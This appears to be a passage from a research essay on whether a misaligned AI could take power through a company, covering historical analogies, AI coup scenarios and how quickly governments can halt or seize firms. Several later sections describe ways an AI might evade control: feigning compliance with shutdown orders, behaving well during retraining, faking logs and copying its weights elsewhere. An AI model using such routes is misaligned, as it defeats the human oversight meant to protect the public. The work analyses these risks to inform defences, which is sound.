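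The East India Company could defeat Indian states but could not resist the British government. By 1772 war, famine in Bengal and bad management had brought it close to bankruptcy, and it asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act appointed a governor-general and council for Bengal, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and military affairs in India.

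For a while the Company defended itself quite well by lobbying. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have handed its affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Lords rejected the bill after King George III let it be known that he would treat its supporters as his enemies, and the government fell. The next government passed a milder law, the India Act of 1784, which left trade and most appointments to the directors but gave a Board of Control that included ministers authority over the Company's civil, military and tax affairs. Parliament later ended the Company's trading monopolies. After the uprising of Indian soldiers that began in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown.

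The Company never turned its troops on Parliament. The troops were months away by sea, while the directors, the shareholders and much of the money were in London. The officers were British subjects. The Crown also lent the Company regular regiments when it needed them, usually at the Company's expense, and the Royal Navy protected its shipping. In 1859 thousands of the Company's European soldiers protested about their transfer to the Crown, but they wanted a bounty for re-enlisting and were not trying to save the directors. About 10,000 of them took a discharge instead.

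Parliament took 85 years to get from the first of these Acts to the last, and the Company conquered most of its territory during that time. Britain had financial reasons to be patient. The National Army Museum notes that customs duties on Company imports once provided a tenth of the exchequer's revenue, and that the state took little interest in regulating the business while it was making large profits. A home state might be just as slow to restrain a technology company that was making it rich, which could give a misaligned AI more time to take power through that company.

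Repeating the East India Company's rise would be much harder today. The Company's charter and British support gave it a lawful way to raise troops, and it expanded while the Mughal Empire was breaking up. No government has allowed a cloud provider to recruit soldiers, and all 50 American states prohibit unauthorised private militias. The technology companies' home countries also have intelligence agencies and large permanent armies close to company headquarters.

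### The Wagner mutiny

Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, had its army much closer to the capital. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had become rich from state catering contracts. His men did much of Russia's fighting in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of them. On 24 June they occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armoured column towards Moscow.

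Few Russian units tried to stop Wagner's men, who shot down several military aircraft. Prigozhin claimed that they had come within 200 kilometres of Moscow. That evening he accepted a deal negotiated by the president of Belarus and turned them round. He died in a plane crash two months later. Western officials suspected that the Russian government had killed him, which it denied. The defence ministry then absorbed many of his fighters and took over much of Wagner's business in Africa.

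The mutiny showed that a private force can move faster than a government can decide what to do about it. It also showed the risk of depending on the state. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the government had paid Wagner 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, over the previous year. Wagner also got its ammunition from the defence ministry, and Prigozhin had complained for months that it sent too little. He said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not the president, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had gone on to Moscow. But no significant part of the army joined him, and without it he would have had to govern a country of over 140 million people with perhaps 25,000 men.

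In both cases, the state allowed a private army because it was useful, and took it over when it became a danger or an embarrassment. A misaligned AI that hired mercenaries would have the same trouble as Prigozhin. The mercenaries would need weapons and somewhere to train, and they could desert or report their employer.

### Weapons that AI builds or captures

Machines might not desert, as human soldiers sometimes do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-enabled coups* in April 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. The full report behind it explains how AI could remove the need for human soldiers, and warns that people who stage a coup with deceptive AI systems might later lose power to them.

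Davidson and his co-authors assume AI better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and able to run robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. AI in 2025 was far less capable than this. It has since become much better at hacking, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, but no robot can yet replace an infantry soldier.

Like Karnofsky, Davidson and his co-authors start from the number of copies a company could run. They expect the largest AI company to have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Because the copies would work around the clock, they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers and developers. They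 conclude that one company's AI could do more thinking about weapons in months than everyone else does in a decade.

At the upper end of the range, this follows easily. At the lower end, the AI workforce would be a quarter the size of today's global research workforce, although all of it could work on one problem. The report gives reasons to expect the upper end, including that AI will probably become more efficient than the brain. These figures measure how much thinking the company could do, which is only part of making a weapon.

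#### Capturing a state's weapons

Instead of manufacturing weapons, an AI might take control of automated ones that a state already had. The company could supply the armed forces with AI that was secretly loyal to someone else, or its AI could design the systems that other contractors sold. The AI might also hack the weapons once they were in use. *AI-enabled coups* argues that many different systems could share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry, which would make capturing many at once more plausible.

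In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these did not give the companies control of an army. The method can work only after armed forces have replaced many of their soldiers with autonomous machines, which they have not done. Armed forces could also buy from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough machines to stage a coup, as the report recommends.

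The AI might not need most of the army. The report points out that coups have succeeded with very small forces when others stood aside, including 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. It also mentions Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew the president, but French troops put him back in office within days. An AI that captured one country's weapons would still have to deal with other countries. It would also have won its first victory by taking over a state's army, which is quite different from ruling as a company.

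#### Building weapons privately

An AI that built its own weapons would not have to wait for armies to automate. The report accepts that private armies are impractical today because they take a long time to build and involve too many people to keep secret. But it argues that AI could change both conditions by designing weapons faster and making them in factories without human workers, who might alert the authorities.

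In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates its own work, invents years' worth of technology in months and raises trillions of dollars. It openly builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. The chief executive has the robots make small drones only at the end, when the government tries to break the company up, and the drones overpower the country's leaders. According to a footnote, setting out directly to build a secret army would be riskier and less plausible than first gaining ordinary industrial dominance. The footnote compares the second route to that of Britain, whose early lead in industry later helped it win wars.

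The need to build factories would slow a company trying to build a robot army. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even if all of them had been capable soldiers, they would have made up roughly one army division. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and at least as many to run them.

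The supply of reducers is another constraint. These are precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, when the government was directing the economy.

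These estimates assume that people are in charge and that robots are not yet building many other robots, so a very capable AI could probably beat the estimates. Drones are also much easier to make than humanoids. The world already produces about 16 million a year, and during the war in Ukraine small workshops expanded production without large factories. But drones can't guard a prison or run a ministry, so an AI could do a great deal of damage with them and still need people or better robots to govern.

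New weapons also have to be tested. AI can simulate a design, but a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, and unfamiliar machines tend to fail in unexpected ways. SpaceX employs some of the world's best rocket engineers, but its first full Starship rocket broke up about four minutes after launch in April 2023. A company trying to hide a weapon would have to test it where outsiders wouldn't notice the failures.

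Building an arsenal in secret gets harder as the project grows. Factories use a lot of electricity, need building permits and receive deliveries from other firms, and satellites can photograph them. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the American public, but it had the government's help and wartime censorship, and Soviet spies still found out. An AI with no human workers would have fewer insiders who could expose it, but it would still have suppliers and neighbours who might notice. General-purpose factories are harder to recognise as a threat, so open industrial growth seems a better plan for the AI than a hidden arsenal.

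### Outgrowing everyone else

A company that produced most of the world's goods might be able to buy what it wanted, and could arm itself quickly if anyone objected. Davidson considers this possibility at the end of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. *AI-enabled coups* explains how a short lead could become a large one. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. The leader could then buy up most of the world's AI chips, lobby for helpful regulation or sabotage its rivals.

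Such a company would control nearly all of the world's useful thinking, but it would also need physical capital, such as factories, machines and power stations. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this. The company would never catch up by spending $1 trillion a year, even though that is more than the US government spends on physical capital. It would have to build machines that could make more machines, and overtake everyone else before a rival developed equally good AI.

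Davidson assumes, generously by his own account, that the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows 512-fold to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion.

The outcome depends on the doubling time, and Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AI matches people at most work is about a year. At that rate, nine months is three quarters of a doubling, so the company's wealth would grow by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.75), to $1.7 trillion. That is less than 0.5% of what everyone else had. Reaching $400 trillion would take 8.6 doublings, or about 8.6 years.

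| Time for the capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| Six months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| One year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The calculation also holds the rest of the world's capital constant at $400 trillion. This makes little difference over nine months but matters a lot over eight years, because other companies and countries would have time to develop similar AI and build their own robot factories.

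#### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also finds a doubling time of around a year, at least with present technology, for an economy without human workers that puts everything it makes into building more of itself. He calculates this from official American data on what 402 industries buy from one another.

Individual machines could pay for themselves much sooner. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would do so after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. But the economy cannot double every six weeks, because the mines, steelworks, power stations and machine-tool plants that the robots depend on would also have to double, and these take much longer to pay for themselves.

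The more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how far the result depends on its assumptions. Allowing for the cost of robots and computers, construction delays and scarcer resources, it finds that output would double in nine months to 1.2 years if all of it went into growth. If people consumed some of the output, doubling might take 1.2 to 2.2 years. Even with free labour, no construction delays and every factory running nonstop, doubling would take six months. Davidson's monthly doubling is six times as fast, so it would need machines very different from today's.

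These rates are for an economy already designed for growth. Ours makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast, and Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first. A company that started with $1 trillion could choose what to build, so it might reach the faster rate sooner. It would still have to buy equipment from suppliers that have no competitors, such as ASML, and they could demand a large share of the profits.

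Both of Binder's calculations assume no new technology beyond what is needed to automate work, but very capable AI would presumably invent some. Davidson makes a similar point in a later addition to his essay, where he says he now thinks the calculation should start after AI has rapidly improved its own software, not when it first matches people. More capable AI might design machines that copy themselves much faster, so he finds it more plausible than before that a company could outgrow the world. In the essay as a whole, he considers this plausible but unlikely.

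#### Would growth be enough?

Being richer than other countries doesn't necessarily give a company or country the power to command them. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. A large enough lead in technology might remove that protection. The summary of Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that an economy twice the size of a rival's could be the equivalent of 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. This is speculation about machines that nobody has designed, and a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might act before losing it.

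A temporary lead would also have to become permanent. Forethought suggests that whoever was ahead could do this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Factories in space would be beyond the reach of the police, and SpaceX already launches most of what goes into orbit. But its launch sites and rocket factories are on the ground, mostly in the United States, and the company would depend on them until its industry in space could supply itself.

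Davidson's most important condition is that governments do not intervene. He expects that the company would have to lobby hard to prevent intervention, and that governments would have very strong national security reasons to step in, because industrial power can become military power. Growth alone therefore cannot make up for having no army, since the company would need armed forces to leave it alone throughout the months when it was still weaker than they were.

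Even if the company's physical capital doubled every month for nine months, after six months it would own $64 trillion of it, about a seventh of the world's total, with nearly nine tenths of its growth still to come. It would already have had to grow to 64 times its starting size, on land inside some country's borders. Antitrust cases often last for years, so the courts might not stop it in time, but a government that recognised the danger could send soldiers long before the final doubling.

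## How quickly can governments stop, seize or break up a company?

When a government wants to stop, seize or break up a company, officials usually send a letter or file a lawsuit. Managers comply because they know what could happen if they refused, so governments seldom need soldiers. How long this takes depends mostly on what the government wants. An order to stop selling something can take effect the same day, but breaking up a large company can take most of a decade. The table shows the time from a government's first formal step to the first important effect in eight cases.

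| Case | First formal step | First important effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel mills | President's order, evening of 8 April 1952 | Government takes control at midnight | Hours |
| Anthropic's newest models | Export order, 12 June 2026 | Anthropic disables them for everyone | Under 7 hours |
| Ant Group's share sale | Regulators summon its managers, 2 November 2020 | Stock exchange suspends the sale, 3 November | 1 day |
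| US telephone and telegraph companies | Resolution of Congress, 16 July 1918 | Post Office takes control, 1 August | 16 days |
| Telegram | France arrests its owner, 24 August 2024 | Telegram promises more help to police, 23 September | 30 days |
| TikTok in the United States | Law of 24 April 2024 | Chinese owner gives up control, 22 January 2026 | 21 months |
| Google's search business | Lawsuit, 20 October 2020 | Court orders changes but no breakup, September 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
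| AT&T | Lawsuit, 20 November 1974 | Company divides, 1 January 1984 | 9 years |

### Orders to stop

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security without giving details, and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company had seen a demonstration and thought the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

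Anthropic obeyed anyway and disabled both models for everybody rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Kahn (2026) reports that the company announced this late on Friday, so it had complied in less than seven hours.

The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even in an office in California. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The department generally draws these powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and few other laws would have let the government move so fast. The department's regulations let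 officials impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the Act exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review.

The department eased the restriction in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Fable 5 returned the next day. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had added safeguards against cyber misuse. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). But Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that officials had still not told the company why they imposed the controls.

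Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* quotes Anthropic as saying that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard.

This is the best evidence that a home state can quickly stop an AI company from offering a product. One government's letter cut off the models' customers worldwide. But the order was narrow, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. As Anthropic described it, the order did not require the company to delete Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or prevent its American employees from using them. A misaligned model that had taken control of its developer would have lost its customers for 18 days but could have kept its computers and its access to the company's own systems.

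### Bills that would require an off switch

Export controls were an improvised way to stop an AI model. The United States still had no comprehensive AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed at least two bills that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to limit or shut down their own models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but the bill would not give officials a way to shut models down directly. The department could issue an order if an AI sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions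 from monitoring, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and officials could check compliance through audits and site inspections.

A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of Amazon Web Services' daily revenue, so the fine alone might not compel a large cloud provider to comply.

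The bill covers an AI system only if a company offers it to outsiders, training cost more than $100 million, and the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied. The bill would also not cover a misaligned AI that its developer used only internally, and Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them.

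On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hopes to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If he fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September to speed up the bill. One senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul did, arguing that a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for some AI rules, but expects the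 split between a Democratic Congress and a Republican president to make their timing uncertain.

### Taking over a company

In a seizure, a government takes physical or legal control of a company or its assets, which goes further than ordering it to stop. The United States took over its entire telephone and telegraph industry during the First World War. Telegraph workers were threatening to strike, and Western Union refused to let a government board settle the dispute. Congress authorised the takeover on 16 July 1918, and the Post Office took control at the end of the month.

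Callers would have noticed little change at first. AT&T's own managers continued to run its network under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, and the government agreed to cover the company's interest and dividends. Burleson later raised long-distance rates. The government returned the companies' property after a year, nearly nine months after the fighting ended.

President Harry Truman moved faster in 1952 and had less success. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. On the evening of 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills from midnight. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and run the mills for the government. They did, but before midnight their lawyers went to a judge's home and asked him to stop the seizure.

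On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. The government had held them for 55 days. After the ruling, the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks. Congress had authorised the 1918 takeover, but in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to let the government seize companies in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. His opinion has influenced later courts more than any other in the case.

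Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war can close any facility for wire communication, have its equipment removed, or put it under government control and compensate the owner. A national emergency is enough for a president to do the same to radio transmitters, which would include the ground stations of a satellite network. Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

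Section 706 dates from the era of telegraph offices and switchboards. It is unclear whether a cloud data centre counts as a facility for wire communication, and it is not obvious that a misaligned AI counts as a threat of war. If a president used the section to seize a cloud provider, the company's lawyers would probably argue that he had exceeded his powers, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. However, the steel case also shows that a government can take control first and defend itself in court afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after the seizure, and a government could disconnect many servers in that time.

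### Pressure on owners and managers

Governments can also put pressure on the people who own or run a company, and sometimes the threat of a law is enough. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) describes a 1987 scandal over the sale of advanced equipment to the Soviet Union by a subsidiary of Toshiba, the Japanese electronics company. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours of a US Senate vote to ban the company's products for at least two years. The United States could put pressure on a foreign company in this way because Toshiba depended on the US market.

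China stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale with even less formality. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was about to raise around $34 billion. On 24 October 2020 its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The regulators summoned him and Ant's top two executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was to begin. Ma then disappeared from public view for nearly three months. He did not give up control of Ant until January 2023. Alipay kept working throughout, so the government showed that it could quickly discipline the owner of a payment system without interrupting payments.

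France had no such authority over Telegram, a messaging app based in Dubai, but its owner, Pavel Durov, sometimes travelled to Paris. French police arrested him on 24 August 2024 as he got off his plane. Prosecutors accused Telegram of ignoring requests for information about criminals who used it. Four days later a judge released Durov on bail of €5 million and forbade him to leave the country. On 23 September Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. Durov later said that the policy had changed little. Even so, the arrest probably achieved more than years of unanswered letters, and France didn't need access to Telegram's servers to make it.

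Pressure worked less well against Anthropic in early 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. On 27 February President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. That label, usually meant for companies with links to hostile countries, would stop defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

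Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban and the label because she thought the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, issued under another law, while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies. It had kept both of its restrictions. Zafar notes that the export order in June came after this dispute, but the timing does not show that the dispute led to the order.

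#### The White House and Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the US government pressed Nvidia to keep its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had admitted to an affair, and the New York Times had reported that he was close to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. According to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026), the newspaper's sources said that American intelligence officials believed China had recruited the Megaspeed executive to spy on him. China calls the allegation baseless, and NPR had not confirmed it independently.

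Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump had called him that week and urged him to resist removal, according to a New York Times report cited in The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons*. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board brought him back six days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors.

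CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of calls in which the directors asked for and received assurances that Huang was not under investigation and that the government did not consider him a security risk. The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement* quotes Trump confirming that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly".

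The president had no legal power to choose Nvidia's chief executive, and the board first ignored his wishes. He still got the result he wanted within 11 days of the resignation, without issuing an order. This suggests that a home state has considerable informal influence over a company's leadership. A government may also protect the people in charge even when its own officials are worried about them. According to CBS News, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed Trump on the intelligence in May, though Trump denies hearing about it then. An AI that worked through a well-connected chief executive could benefit from the same protection.

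In 2025, a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House removed a measure on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach three others, all of which would restrict China's access to advanced chips or the machines that make them. A company can therefore delay a law for a year or more by lobbying, but it can lose that influence in a few weeks.

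### Breaking a company up

The breakup of AT&T, the largest in modern times, took more than nine years. The US Justice Department sued in November 1974, accusing the company of using its control of local telephone lines to keep out rivals in equipment and long-distance calls. The trial did not start until 1981. The two sides settled in January 1982, and AT&T then had two years to prepare. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone business, which became seven regional companies.

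The US government has sometimes failed to break up large technology companies. It sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later. In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. President Trump has said he once thought of breaking up Nvidia but "found out it's not easy in that business" (Fortune, 2025).

The cases against Google have also been slow. The Justice Department sued over its search business in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines while the case was under way. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and ordered the company to share some of its search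 data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

A second federal case, over Google's advertising technology, began in January 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in April 2025, and the Justice Department asked her to order the company to sell its advertising exchange. At closing arguments in November 2025, she worried that a sale would take too long because Google would appeal first.

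TikTok's forced sale is the closest recent example of a government making an owner it distrusted give up control of a technology company. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, to sell its American business, but no sale followed. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and TikTok closed its American service the next evening. It reopened about half a day later because Trump, who was about to take office again, promised to delay enforcement. He then delayed it five times. On 22 January 2026 ByteDance transferred control to a group of mainly American investors and kept just under 20 per cent.

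The law put pressure on TikTok through its suppliers. Apple and Google faced penalties of up to $5,000 per American user if they kept the app in their stores, as did companies such as Oracle if they continued to host its data. TikTok had around 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was about $850 billion. Pressure on suppliers could also work against a company whose managers had lost control of it, because a government can threaten suppliers without the company's cooperation.

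A breakup is too slow to stop an AI that is already seizing power. A breakup beforehand might still help, by making each company less useful to such an AI. Seven smaller cloud providers with separate staff and permissions would be harder to capture than one large one, unless they all used the same AI to run their systems.

### Why a misaligned AI might be harder to stop

The times in the table begin with a government's first formal step. With a hidden AI, most of the delay would probably come before that, while officials worked out what was wrong and argued about what to do. The Nvidia affair gives some idea of how long this can take. Megaspeed denies accusations that it sent restricted chips to China. According to CBS News, the treasury secretary said that other agencies had wanted "for months" to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Lau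 and colleagues note that Commerce did so on 23 November, the day Huang got his job back.

In that case, officials knew whom they suspected and had recordings of her conversations. If a misaligned AI were involved, they might have only some strange entries in a company's logs and a few engineers who disagreed about what they meant. Officials would also need evidence strong enough to persuade a judge, or a president who had just spoken with the company's chief executive.

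Once a government decided to act, it would need somebody who could carry out its orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter and rely on its staff to switch off the models. In 1918 and 1952 the government relied even more on the companies it had seized, leaving their managers in place because it had nobody else who could run a telephone network or a steel mill. That kind of takeover would be of little use if the managers depended on a misaligned AI, because the government would be giving instructions to the same system. To take real control, it would need people who could run the company's computers without the AI, or it would have to be prepared to turn the computers off.

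Changing a company's owners can also leave its software in place. Under the TikTok deal, the new American business licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and is supposed to retrain it on American data. Retraining is a much weaker safeguard if the software is a capable AI that can recognise it is being retrained and behave well until the process ends.

The people in all these cases had much to lose. Durov could not leave France, Ma lost control of his company, and Toshiba's leaders gave up their jobs to save the business. Anthropic's managers obeyed an order they thought was mistaken because defying it could have led to criminal charges. A misaligned AI would not fear any of this, but the people it worked through would. An engineer who learned that the police wanted the AI disconnected might readily help. Fear of the law would therefore remain useful for as long as people who felt it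 could still shut the AI down.

The AI might also comply with an order like the one in June by withdrawing a model from customers and publishing a polite statement. Officials would see what they had asked for while the AI kept working inside the company. The inspections in the AI Kill Switch Act are meant to catch this continued work, but inspectors would depend heavily on records kept by the systems they were inspecting, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had experimented with false logs. Inspectors could get better evidence from sources the AI did not control, such as the electricity supplier's meters or the cables leaving the building.

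Even if a government closed the company completely, any copies that the AI had placed elsewhere would remain. A model is a set of files. If it has two trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each takes up one byte, the files total two terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes, while Anthropic took several hours to comply with the government's order. Developers can make copying harder by limiting how much data leaves the machines that store their models, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do so. But an AI that controlled the company's systems might be able to lift the limit.

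Some copies are on other companies' clouds, because developers also sell their models there. The government could send orders to those companies as well. But if a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the government cannot recall it.

A copy of the AI that had lost its company would be much less dangerous, but it could look for another company to use. The government would then have to start again with a company it had no reason to suspect.

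## Could governments act against a company they depend on?

A government can stop a company only if it has power over something the company needs and can manage without the company's services. That power depends on where the company keeps its people and machines. The home state has legal authority over the headquarters and senior staff. A host state has some of the company's data centres, offices or other assets in its territory. A customer state uses the company's services but has none of its important assets.

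### What each state can reach

| What the company needs | Home state | Host state | Customer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Can give them orders or arrest them | Can reach managers of the local subsidiary | Can arrest a director who visits |
| Engineers | Can question or instruct most senior ones | Can reach those who work there | Has none to reach |
| Data centres | Can seize those at home and order the company to close others | Can seize those on its soil | Has none to seize |
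| Power supply | Can cut it at home | Can cut it to local sites | Has none to cut |
| Bank accounts | Can freeze those at home and put pressure on foreign banks | Can freeze local accounts | Can stop residents paying the company |
| Network connections | Can block the service at home or have the company withdraw it anywhere | Can block the service locally | Can block the service locally |

The home state has a great advantage because it can give orders to the people who run the whole company. The American directive of June 2026 cut off two Anthropic models worldwide because the company's managers obeyed it. American law also affects people abroad through American firms. According to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), the United States has sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court, and one of the court's judges, Kimberly Prost, has reportedly lost her Google and Amazon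 accounts.

A host state can switch off the machines on its soil, but it would struggle to run them. A cloud provider spreads a customer's data over many machines, and the police would need the provider's software and staff to make sense of any machines they seized. Some of that software may run in another country. AWS's main commercial cloud, for example, handles changes to users' permissions from Virginia.

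A customer state can do little against the company beyond telling internet providers to block it and banks to refuse payments to it. Blocking works less well against satellite internet, because a smuggled dish bypasses the local network. Iran bans Starlink, but many Iranians use it.

### Brazil against X and Starlink

In 2024 Brazil forced two of Elon Musk's companies to obey its courts, although neither was based there. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered the social network X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. In April Musk said X would restore them, and Moraes opened an inquiry into him. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying the judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilians could still use the site, but X no longer had anyone in the country whom Moraes could compel to obey.

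On 28 August he gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative. It refused, and on 30 August he ordered Brazil's internet providers to block X. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who got round the block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and most lost access within a day or two.

Moraes also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover fines that X had not paid. SpaceX did not own X then, but he treated the two companies as one group because Musk controlled both. Starlink told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X until the court released its money, and promised its customers free service in the meantime. On 3 September it agreed to block X. The regulator could have withdrawn Starlink's licence and seized equipment at its 23 Brazilian ground stations.

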